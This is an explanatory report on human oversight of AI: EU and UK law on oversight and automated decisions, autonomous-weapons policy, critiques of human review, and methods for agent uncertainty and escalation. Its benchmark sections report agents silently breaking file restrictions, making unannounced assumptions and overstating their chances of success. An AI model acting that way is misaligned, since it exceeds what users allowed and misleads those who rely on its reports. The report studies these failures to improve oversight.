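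- **Disregard the output.** In any particular situation, the recruiter can decide not to use the program, or can override or reverse its result.
- **Stop the system.** A "stop" button or similar procedure must bring it to a halt in a safe state.

These clauses describe what overseers must be able to do but don't oblige them to do it. They also don't require the system to escalate uncertain decisions. A ranking program that never refers a decision to a person could comply, provided that someone can follow its work and intervene. Article 14 thus leaves the deferral rule to the provider, and usually also leaves open whether the overseer is in the loop or on the loop.

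The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. The deployer must not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches and their errors were independent, only 4% of false matches would pass both checks, but two people who compare the same blurred photographs will often make the same mistake. Policing, migration, border control and asylum are among the settings where a false match can do the most harm, but the EU or a member state can waive the requirement for authorities in these areas if it considers the double check disproportionate.

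### The deployer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that normal use presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend that use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must inform those people.

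The authority requirement addresses a weakness of approval steps, since a recruiter lacks authority if a manager forbids overrides. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload. An employer could give a well-trained recruiter full authority to reject any ranking but assign them 600 rankings to check each day. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as the "necessary support".

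### When the duties begin

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product safety law. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Articles 14 and 26 are therefore law, but nobody has to comply with them yet.

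The high-risk rules will apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, so some systems may never have to comply. If a company lawfully sells one unit of its ranking program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model to private employers for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

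The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of all AI systems must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26's stricter requirement for competent overseers still applies to high-risk systems.

### The duty to be aware of automation bias

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe the Act's clause on automation bias as, to their knowledge, the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain why the Act names only this one. The Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person.

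The law explicitly places the duty on the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions. But the deployer controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload, training and what happens to an employee who turns out to be wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that the deployer shares the duty for the causes it controls. They also expect some providers to treat the clause as a notice requirement and only add a sentence to the manual.

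Enforcement is difficult because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a regulator should ask whether the provider's measures worked and could treat biased decisions as evidence that they did not. But a single decision rarely proves bias. A recruiter who accepted one bad ranking may have relied on the program, or she may have considered the applicant carefully and made her own mistake. Researchers usually establish automation bias through experiments with many decisions, and recreating a workplace as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think expert witnesses are the most practical option. An expert could, for example, examine the training material or look for timestamps that show decisions made too quickly for a real review.

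The expert must also know what the unbiased decision would have been. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, the provider promises that the selection rate for a minority group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the program selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 30% and the men's is 40%, so the ratio is 75% and the result fails the provider's test. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed thresholds. An overseer who accepted this result might have been biased or right, and no agreed standard exists to decide which.

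The duty could also lead a provider to reduce the risk of over-reliance by having its system express doubt freely, which would encourage overseers to reject correct outputs as well as wrong ones. This would harm the deployer and the people whose cases the overseers then decided wrongly.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Testing each oversight arrangement for bias would be the most rigorous approach, but they expect legislators to be reluctant to accept the expense. A checklist verified by psychologists would cost less but give weaker evidence about any particular workplace.

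They also identify a gap in how the Act classifies systems as high-risk. A provider can assess its own Annex III system as not high-risk, for example because the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But a system meant only to support people can still sway them, and the Act's safeguards against automation bias won't apply because the provider has assumed that this bias won't occur.

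### When human involvement counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

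An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign every decision and claiming that a person made it. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, had given a poor score to an applicant known as OQ, and a lender refused the loan. If only the refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA had merely calculated a number. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

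The judges considered the practical effect of a low credit score, which led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Treating the score as mere preparation for the lender's decision would have made Article 22 easy to circumvent, according to the reasoning quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The applicant would have had no rights against the agency that calculated the score, and the lender might have been unable to explain it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

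The ruling makes a signature a much weaker defence, but the court gave no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A bank employee who follows the score in 98% of cases may or may not be checking it, so a high rate of agreement is as ambiguous as a log without interventions.

A deployer that complies with the AI Act may still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act regulates how providers and deployers arrange oversight, while the SCHUFA test considers the whole process that leads to the decision. A bank could train its staff, warn them about automation bias and give them full power to override the system, and its decisions could still count as automated. In its 2025 briefing, the EDPS similarly recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is deciding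 by itself and arrange oversight accordingly. The EDPS presents the briefing as practical guidance, not legal interpretation.

Article 22 may change because the European Commission proposed amending it in a separate package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change.

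The United Kingdom has already moved in the direction EDRi feared. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not qualify.

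Under the British test, as under the SCHUFA ruling, a token signature is not enough, but the consequences of failing the test are milder. Organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, remain more tightly restricted.

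A right to human intervention lets the person affected by a decision start the escalation. This can catch errors that neither the system nor its overseer would notice. For example, an applicant may know that the income on file belongs to someone with the same name. But the right protects only people who learn of the decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it, and the reviewer sees the case after the decision is made.

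### The American standard for weapons

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have said that "appropriate" has no single meaning for all weapons and situations. In their view, human judgment requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control each shot.

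The standard is therefore looser than what Article 36 wanted, which was for humans to approve each attack. A commander who understands an autonomous weapon and chooses when and where to use it could meet the standard without seeing any of the targets. The directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, but it exempts some types, including certain defensive systems that an operator supervises.

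The directive contains an escalation rule. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and place that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or obtain further input from an operator. A weapon can easily check whether a time limit has passed, but recognising that civilians have entered the area is much harder. Article 14 of the AI Act has no equivalent escalation rule.

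### The negotiations in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023, the group of governmental experts that handles the detailed work listed limits on a weapon's targets and on the duration, area and scale of its operation as ways to comply with the law. A 2025 draft added the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the term the United States prefers, with "control", the term campaigners use.

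In 2026, the group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots urged states to spend one year turning these elements into a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

The convention's review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. According to Anews, a Turkish news outlet, states gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The group will then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

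Supporters of a treaty argue that the general laws of war are not specific enough. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, which makes it hard to judge whether an attack will spare civilians. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Supporters also fear that delay will let armed forces build their plans around the weapons before any rules exist.

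Opponents reply that the laws of war, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, already apply to every weapon. The United States has argued in earlier sessions that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian deaths. Existing law sets standards for an attack, but it doesn't settle how much a person must know about each target or how long before the strike they may decide. A treaty on human control would have to answer both questions.

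In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most others want. Anews reported that major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules. Campaigners have suggested moving the negotiations to the General Assembly, where a majority could adopt a treaty. Such a treaty would not bind states that refused to join, which might include those with the most advanced weapons.

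### Green's critique

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules of this kind wrongly assume people can oversee algorithms well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches, all of which make this assumption. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise an official's discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green reviews the empirical research and concludes that people generally can't do what these policies ask, since they often defer to bad advice and override good advice.

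He also argues that the policies do harm even when everyone follows them. The promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm that would otherwise look too inaccurate or too controversial. When the algorithm then causes harm, the official who approved the output can become a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that would otherwise fall on the agency and the vendor. The promise of oversight also gives the public a false sense of security.

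Several cases the EDPS describes fit this argument. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisers had authority to change the result, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but many issued them without proper review because their managers' targets rewarded volume. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

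The EDPS uses such cases to illustrate mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide, that they know what to do, and that their oversight can make up for a system's defects. The cases show that the cause of a failure can lie with managers rather than with the reviewer's psychology. Because they are a selection of known failures, they can't be used to estimate how often oversight fails.

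Green proposes instead to move the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for that decision and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It would then have to make this justification available for public review, and could proceed only with democratic approval. Under this rule, the Polish employment service would have had to show in advance that its advisers could recognise and correct wrong classifications under their normal workload.

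People can have useful roles in a decision besides catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list several, such as explaining the decision, treating the affected person with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. A benefits officer who listens to a claimant may be doing something worthwhile even if the decisions are no more accurate. This is a good reason to keep some human roles that don't improve accuracy. It doesn't justify the role of an officer who has no time to listen, or a policy that promises to prevent errors.

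Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), accepts that the people who oversee AI are often unreliable and proposes checks on them similar to those that democracies place on officials. Democracies use divided powers and public justification, for example, to limit the damage that incompetent or dishonest officials can do. Laux's proposal is compatible with Green's, since an agency could test such checks before relying on them.

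Green's requirement can harm people by delaying an algorithm that would have been better than the officials it assists, who make mistakes and have biases of their own. A trial before deployment may also overstate how well overseers perform, because they know they are being watched and have not yet done the job for long. These problems are reasons to compare the algorithm with current practice and to repeat the test after deployment, but weak reasons to adopt an oversight arrangement that nobody has tested. The AI Act does not clearly rule out untested arrangements. It requires oversight to be effective, but Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

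## How a system detects that it is uncertain

A rule that escalates uncertain cases needs a measure of uncertainty, usually a confidence score that should be high when the system is likely to be right and low when it isn't. Engineers can produce this score in several ways, all of which can fail without warning when conditions change.

### Calibration

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far a score departs from calibration. To calculate it, an analyst groups cases by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

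Suppose a program assesses ten benefit claims. It reports 90% confidence in five of them and gets four right (80%), a gap of 10 percentage points. It reports 60% confidence in the other five and gets two right (40%), a gap of 20 points. Each group contains half the cases, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

A program with a lower calibration error can be less useful. A second program might make the same ten decisions but report 60% confidence in every one. Six of the ten are right, so its calibration error is zero, but its scores don't help a caseworker choose which claims to check. With the first program, a caseworker who checks the five low-confidence claims will see three of the four mistakes.

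*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reporting a ranking measure alongside calibration. A common one, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first program's AUROC is 0.71, and the second's is 0.5, which is no better than chance. The paper also warns that the calibration error depends on how the analyst groups the cases, so a different grouping can change which method looks best.

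### Signals of doubt

Most classifiers calculate a probability for each possible answer. A program that reads scans may give 85% to one disease and 15% to another, and a language model does the same for each word or word fragment it might write next. These probabilities require no extra computation, but they can mislead when several wordings express one answer. For example, a model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" looks less certain than it is.

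Predicted probabilities are also unreliable under new conditions. A program built to diagnose three diseases must divide 100% probability among them, even when the patient has a fourth, and may give one of them 95%. Engineers can use past cases to correct probabilities that are systematically too high, but the correction may no longer work if the hospital buys a different scanner.

Disagreement between answers is another sign of uncertainty. Engineers train several models separately, or run one language model several times with some randomness, and count how often the answers match. For text, they should first group answers with the same meaning. This method is harder to use with agents, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences, and repeating a long task ten times takes a lot of computation.

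Separately trained models may disagree on an unfamiliar case, so disagreement is a useful sign of uncertainty when conditions change. But models that learned from the same data can share a blind spot and agree on the wrong answer. Repeated samples from a single model are even weaker evidence, because a model that learned a fact wrongly may repeat the error in every sample.

A designer can also instruct a language model to state its confidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the agent to rate, before each action, how much the user's request leaves unspecified. A rating of 0.0 means the goal specifies everything, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they did not mention, and 1.0 means critical details are missing. If the rating is above a set threshold, the agent must ask for clarification. The agent reports its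 confidence separately, so a vague request isn't confused with a difficult task.

Stated confidence is easy to collect, but the evidence for its accuracy is mixed. Lin and colleagues cite 2022 research showing that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that training on human preferences could make their stated confidence less reliable and more overconfident. Stated confidence is part of the model's output, so in a new situation it may be as wrong as the answer.

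Detectors of unfamiliar inputs check directly whether a new case differs from the training data. One design stores a numerical summary of each training example and measures how far a new case lies from the nearest ones. A large distance means that the model was trained on few similar cases, however high its confidence. However, an unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to an error, and a familiar-looking one sometimes does. For example, a detector may flag every scan with a new border but miss a rare disease that looks ordinary. Similarly, a detector that relies on the same features as the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow may treat a husky in the snow as familiar.

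### Conformal prediction

A designer can't tell from a raw score where to set the limit. Conformal prediction uses past cases to turn scores into a set of candidate answers, with a statistical guarantee about how often the set contains the right one.

Suppose a council uses a program to send letters to one of three departments: housing, tax or parking. Staff take nine past letters whose correct department they know and look up the probability the program gave to that department. From highest to lowest, the values are 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15. The council wants the set of departments chosen for each letter to include the correct one for at least 80% of letters.

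If a new letter resembles the old ones, its value is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions: above all nine, between any two neighbours, or below all nine. In eight of those positions, it is above the eighth-highest value, 0.40. So the program keeps every department to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.40, and the set has at least an 80% chance of containing the right one.

If a letter scores 0.85 for housing, 0.10 for tax and 0.05 for parking, only housing reaches the 0.40 threshold, so the set is {housing} and the program forwards the letter there. If the scores are 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07, the set is {housing, tax} and the program refers the letter to a clerk. If no department reaches 0.40, the set is empty, and a cautious designer would send that letter to the clerk too.

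The guarantee holds even if the underlying model is poor, although a poor model tends to produce larger sets and more questions. But the guarantee applies to all letters together, not to just the ones that the program handles alone. Suppose that 50 out of 100 letters go to the clerk with sets that all contain the right department. The program could then make mistakes on 20 of the other 50, an error rate of 40%, and still meet the 80% guarantee.

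The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that old and new cases are alike enough that their order makes no difference. If the council introduces a new parking scheme and residents start writing different kinds of letters, the threshold stays at 0.40 but the guarantee no longer holds, and the method does not alert staff to the change.

KnowNo, a robot planner that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help. According to Lin and colleagues, it asks when the set of plausible plans is too large for the robot to proceed alone. For instance, if someone asks for "the cup" and there are two on the counter, the plans for fetching each one may both stay in the set, and the robot would ask which cup to bring.

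The guarantee weakens over a sequence of decisions. Each step changes the situation for the next, so later cases may no longer resemble the calibration cases. Even if the guarantee holds at every step, the risks can add up. If each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of excluding the right choice, a designer can generally promise only that the chance of this happening at least once is no more than 20%.

### Uncertainty over many steps

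The same accumulation affects any agent on a long task. Suppose that each step has a 95% chance of success if all earlier steps succeeded, and that no later step can repair a failure. A 20-step task then succeeds with probability 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step of a task can give the wrong chance of success for the whole task, even when the confidence in each step is calibrated. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. Suppose both steps of a two-step task succeed if the coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 50% is correct for each step and the product is 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

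In experiments, multiplying the probabilities of success at each step could overestimate or underestimate the chance that every step would be correct. On simulated household tasks, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that a model would get all 20 right, but it did so 62% of the time. Multiplying a model's self-reported confidence gave an estimate that was too high. Over chains of four independent questions, a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.20 per question grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the chain.

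Whether an agent needs help also depends on how easily a mistake could be undone, not just on how likely it is. Opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person may be equally likely mistakes, but only the first is easy to undo. Asking is therefore most useful before an irreversible step, while the answer can still change the outcome.

Asking at the very start can be too early, however. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on database tasks with missing or conflicting information. The model identified 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had the task description alone. Similarly, an agent paying invoices may find two conflicting amounts only after opening the accounts. The best time to ask is then after it finds the conflict and before it sends the money.

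An agent that asks for clarification gets information from a person but still makes the decision itself, while an agent that defers hands the decision to the person. For example, if a traveller says that an overnight wait is unacceptable, the agent can still choose the flight. But if a medical program cannot tell which of two diagnoses is right, asking the patient to clarify their request won't help, and the decision should go to a doctor.

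A good clarifying question rules out many possibilities. If eight flights match a request equally well and four leave in the morning, asking whether the traveller wants a morning flight leaves four options, whatever the answer. Asking whether they want one particular flight will probably leave seven.

### A test of agents' confidence

Lin and colleagues tested how well agents predict their own success. Two models answered the same 300 questions by searching for articles, with at most six steps per question. Two smaller models attempted household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator, with up to 50 steps per task. At each step, the agent estimated the probability that it would eventually succeed.

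The last two columns of the table show the average estimate minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, early and late in the runs. A positive number means overconfidence.

| Model and task | Success rate | Calibration error | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 65.7% | 0.125 | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 71.7% | 0.248 | +24.5 | +60.8 |
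| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | 51.4% | 0.209 | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | 31.7% | 0.650 | +30.1 | +83.2 |

Gemini answered the questions more accurately than the other model but had the larger calibration error, so a more capable agent isn't necessarily better at judging its own chances of success. In all four cases, overconfidence was worst late in the run. One reason is that successful runs tend to finish early, so an agent still working near the limit is probably failing, and the agents didn't lower their estimates enough to reflect this.

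Lin and colleagues fitted a simple step counter, a baseline that predicted success only from how many steps the agent had taken. On the household tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, it reached an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for the agent's own estimates. Llama's estimates scored 0.293, well below chance, so a supervisor who trusted them would have done worse than one who ignored them. On the questions, Gemini's estimates separated its successful runs from its failures better than the step counter did, but they were much less well calibrated.

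Recalibrating Llama's estimates against known outcomes reduced their calibration error to zero, but only by making them nearly constant. Their AUROC rose to 0.498, about the same as random guessing. As in the second benefits program, the estimates were perfectly calibrated but gave no information about which cases to check.

Lin and colleagues present these experiments to demonstrate how to evaluate confidence, not to rank methods. Three of the four models are fairly small, and Gemini's runs were so short that its late gap is based on only 13 estimates. The results are good evidence that designers need to test an agent's confidence on its actual task, but weak evidence about any other agent.

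### Whether agents ask when instructions are incomplete

An agent may also be uncertain about what the user wants. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a programmer asked for code to "organize" a list. One model asked whether this meant sorting it and, if so, in which order. Another wrote code that sorted the list by ID in ascending order, without mentioning that it had made a choice.

Trinh and colleagues built 300 software and database tasks to measure this behaviour. Annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task, and the agent could ask a simulated person for them. The person answered only questions that addressed a real gap. The agent had to resolve every gap to pass, so lucky guesses rarely worked.

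With complete information, the four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing. On the software tasks, the rate fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The models could therefore do most of the tasks when fully informed, but they often failed to find out what was missing. No model identified more than 37% of the gaps in the software tasks, and in many cases at least half of the questions were irrelevant.

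The models in that test date from early 2026, but newer models also rarely ask for clarification. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred parts of 48 tasks and ran five models in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and context. The 20,160 runs included some with complete instructions. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked for clarification in an average of 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model.

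The agents' failure to ask about missing restrictions is more worrying. When the goal was missing, they completed 14% of tasks. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as which files were off limits, they completed 77.5%, slightly more than with full instructions, and every completed run broke a restriction. It is unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody gave it, but people do leave rules unstated, and users can't see from the finished work that anything went wrong.

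Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking without answering the agents' questions. They assumed that an agent that asked would then perform as well as it did with full instructions. Under this assumption, the success rate would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a restriction was missing, because agents rarely asked about restrictions.

Agents that write research reports have a similar problem. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave three agents research questions with details removed. On the vaguest versions, an agent based on GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the set of questions, and the other two asked in at most 2%.

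One question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the surgery was not mentioned, an agent wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its answer met half as many of the original question's requirements. Overall, the citations were about as accurate as before, so a reader who checked the sources could easily miss that the report answered a different question.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On information tasks where the user left out a requirement, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which only 24% were about something the user had omitted and 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated.

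How often agents asked depended heavily on the user's instructions. On tasks that required an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the work first, mostly to get confirmation, and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead. About 9% of the simulated users' replies conflicted with the task, and agents that received a conflicting reply scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

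### Asking or assuming

When information is missing, an agent can often reasonably make an assumption instead of asking. If a user requests a chart without mentioning a colour, asking would waste more time than a wrong guess. The agent can also state its assumption so that the user can correct it. In Wen and colleagues' tests, however, runs with stated assumptions usually lost more quality than runs in which the agent didn't notice the missing information. The agents may have noticed the most serious gaps, where any guess was likely to be wrong, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm.

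Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used one agent to detect missing information and another to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two agents solved 69.4% of underspecified software tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. Edwards and Schuster also report that the two agents asked fewer questions on simple tasks.

*CONTRA* (2026) argues that methods that let a model decide whether to ask, including this one, often miss necessary questions. It reports that its own method did better with all four models it tested. A separate detector may still improve on a single agent, even if it overlooks many gaps.

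Developers can also train agents to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering in about 84% of all cases, including clear ones. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions and for finding more of the gaps in its instructions. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work. The low rates of asking in other tests therefore depend at least partly on how developers trained and configured the agents, and are not a fixed limit.

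### Confident errors

Escalation based on confidence catches an error only when the system's confidence score is low, however carefully its designer sets the threshold. In the ten-claim example, the program made one of its four mistakes with 90% confidence, so a caseworker who checked only the low-confidence claims would miss it.

Agents are often confident when they make their decisive mistakes. In Lin and colleagues' household tasks, average confidence in the action where a run first went wrong was 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama. These errors came, on average, about a third of the way through Qwen's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's. Only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's recovered and succeeded. A rule that escalated actions below 80% confidence would probably have missed many of these errors.

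The rate of confident error varies between systems, but the tests of vague instructions give some idea of the range. When Wen and colleagues gave agents the vaguest research questions, 48% to 93% of runs showed no sign that the agent had noticed a problem, depending on the agent and the set of questions. They had deliberately removed information from the questions, so these agents would presumably miss problems less often in everyday use, where many requests are clear enough.

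An organisation can't use its escalation records to measure how often its system fails to ask for help when it should, because those records contain only the cases that the system passed on. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) calls this failure "missed support", meaning that the agent acts alone in a case where help would have materially improved the result. In the paper's example, an agent confidently judges a patient with Alzheimer's disease to be healthy and doesn't consult the available clinician. With the clinician's additional tests, it reaches the right diagnosis.

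Kiyani and colleagues argue that an agent should decide whether to seek help based on how likely help is to improve the result, which may have little to do with the agent's own confidence. The agent can learn whether help makes a difference only when someone provides it, so their method also requests help in a small random share of the cases that look safe. In a hospital, a clinician would sometimes review patients whom the program had confidently declared healthy.

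## How the decision to escalate is made

Even when a system produces a confidence score, someone has to decide how much doubt justifies asking a person for a review. The right amount depends on how much time and money a review takes, how serious an error would be and how skilled the reviewer is.

### The reject option

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out a simple version of this choice for programs that sort inputs into classes. The program can either answer or "reject" the case, which in practice often means passing it to a person. A right answer carries no penalty, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and a rejection carries a penalty of c. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that c must lie between 0 and 1, because if the penalty for a rejection were larger than the penalty for an error, the program would do better to answer every time.

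Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and rejecting a case carries a penalty of c. If the program has a probability p of being wrong, its expected penalty for answering is p, so it should reject the case when p is at least c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the program answers only if it is more than 80% sure, so it answers at both 88% and 96%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the penalty for rejecting can differ from case to case. For example, a specialist's review may cost more than a clerk's.

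Chow's rule charges a fixed price for a rejection, which leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. Suppose that an agent is about to make a payment that has a probability p of being wrong. An error loses L, a review costs c, and the reviewer's detection rate is d. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. If it escalates, the company pays c and still loses L whenever the reviewer misses an error, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Escalating is cheaper when

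p × L > c + p × (1 − d) × L,

which simplifies to

**p > c / (L × d)**

With a review cost of $20, a loss of $5,000 and a detection rate of 0.8, the threshold is 20 / (5,000 × 0.8), or 0.5%. With a detection rate of 0.136, which the next section explains, the threshold rises to about 2.9%.

The difference matters for payments with a 1% chance of error. If the agent makes 1,000 of these payments without review, it makes about ten errors and the company loses $50,000. The better reviewer checks all 1,000 for $20,000 and misses two errors, for a total of $30,000. The weaker reviewer also costs $20,000 but misses between eight and nine errors, for a total of about $63,000. The company would lose less money with no review than with the weaker reviewer, although all ten errors would go through. It would lose even less if it could raise the detection rate to 0.8 for less than $20,000.

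The formula assumes that the reviewer never refuses a correct payment and that the company avoids every error the reviewer recognises. If the better reviewer also refused 5% of correct payments, at a cost of $200 each, the threshold would rise from 0.5% to about 0.75%. If instead only half of the refusals took effect in time, the threshold would double from 0.5% to 1%.

A threshold as low as 0.5% also requires a very accurate confidence score. At that level of risk, 1,000 payments would produce only about five errors, so a company would need a long record to check whether the score was calibrated. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are badly wrong.

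### Asking where the person is better

The formula uses one detection rate for every case, but people are much better at some cases than others. Suppose a doctor has time to read 100 of 200 scans. On 100 blurred scans, the program and the doctor are each right 60% of the time. On the other 100, which show patients with metal implants, the program is right 85% of the time and the doctor 97%. A system that escalates the cases it is least certain about sends the doctor the blurred scans, and the hospital gets 60 + 85 = 145 diagnoses right. If it sends the implant scans instead, the hospital gets 60 + 97 = 157 right.

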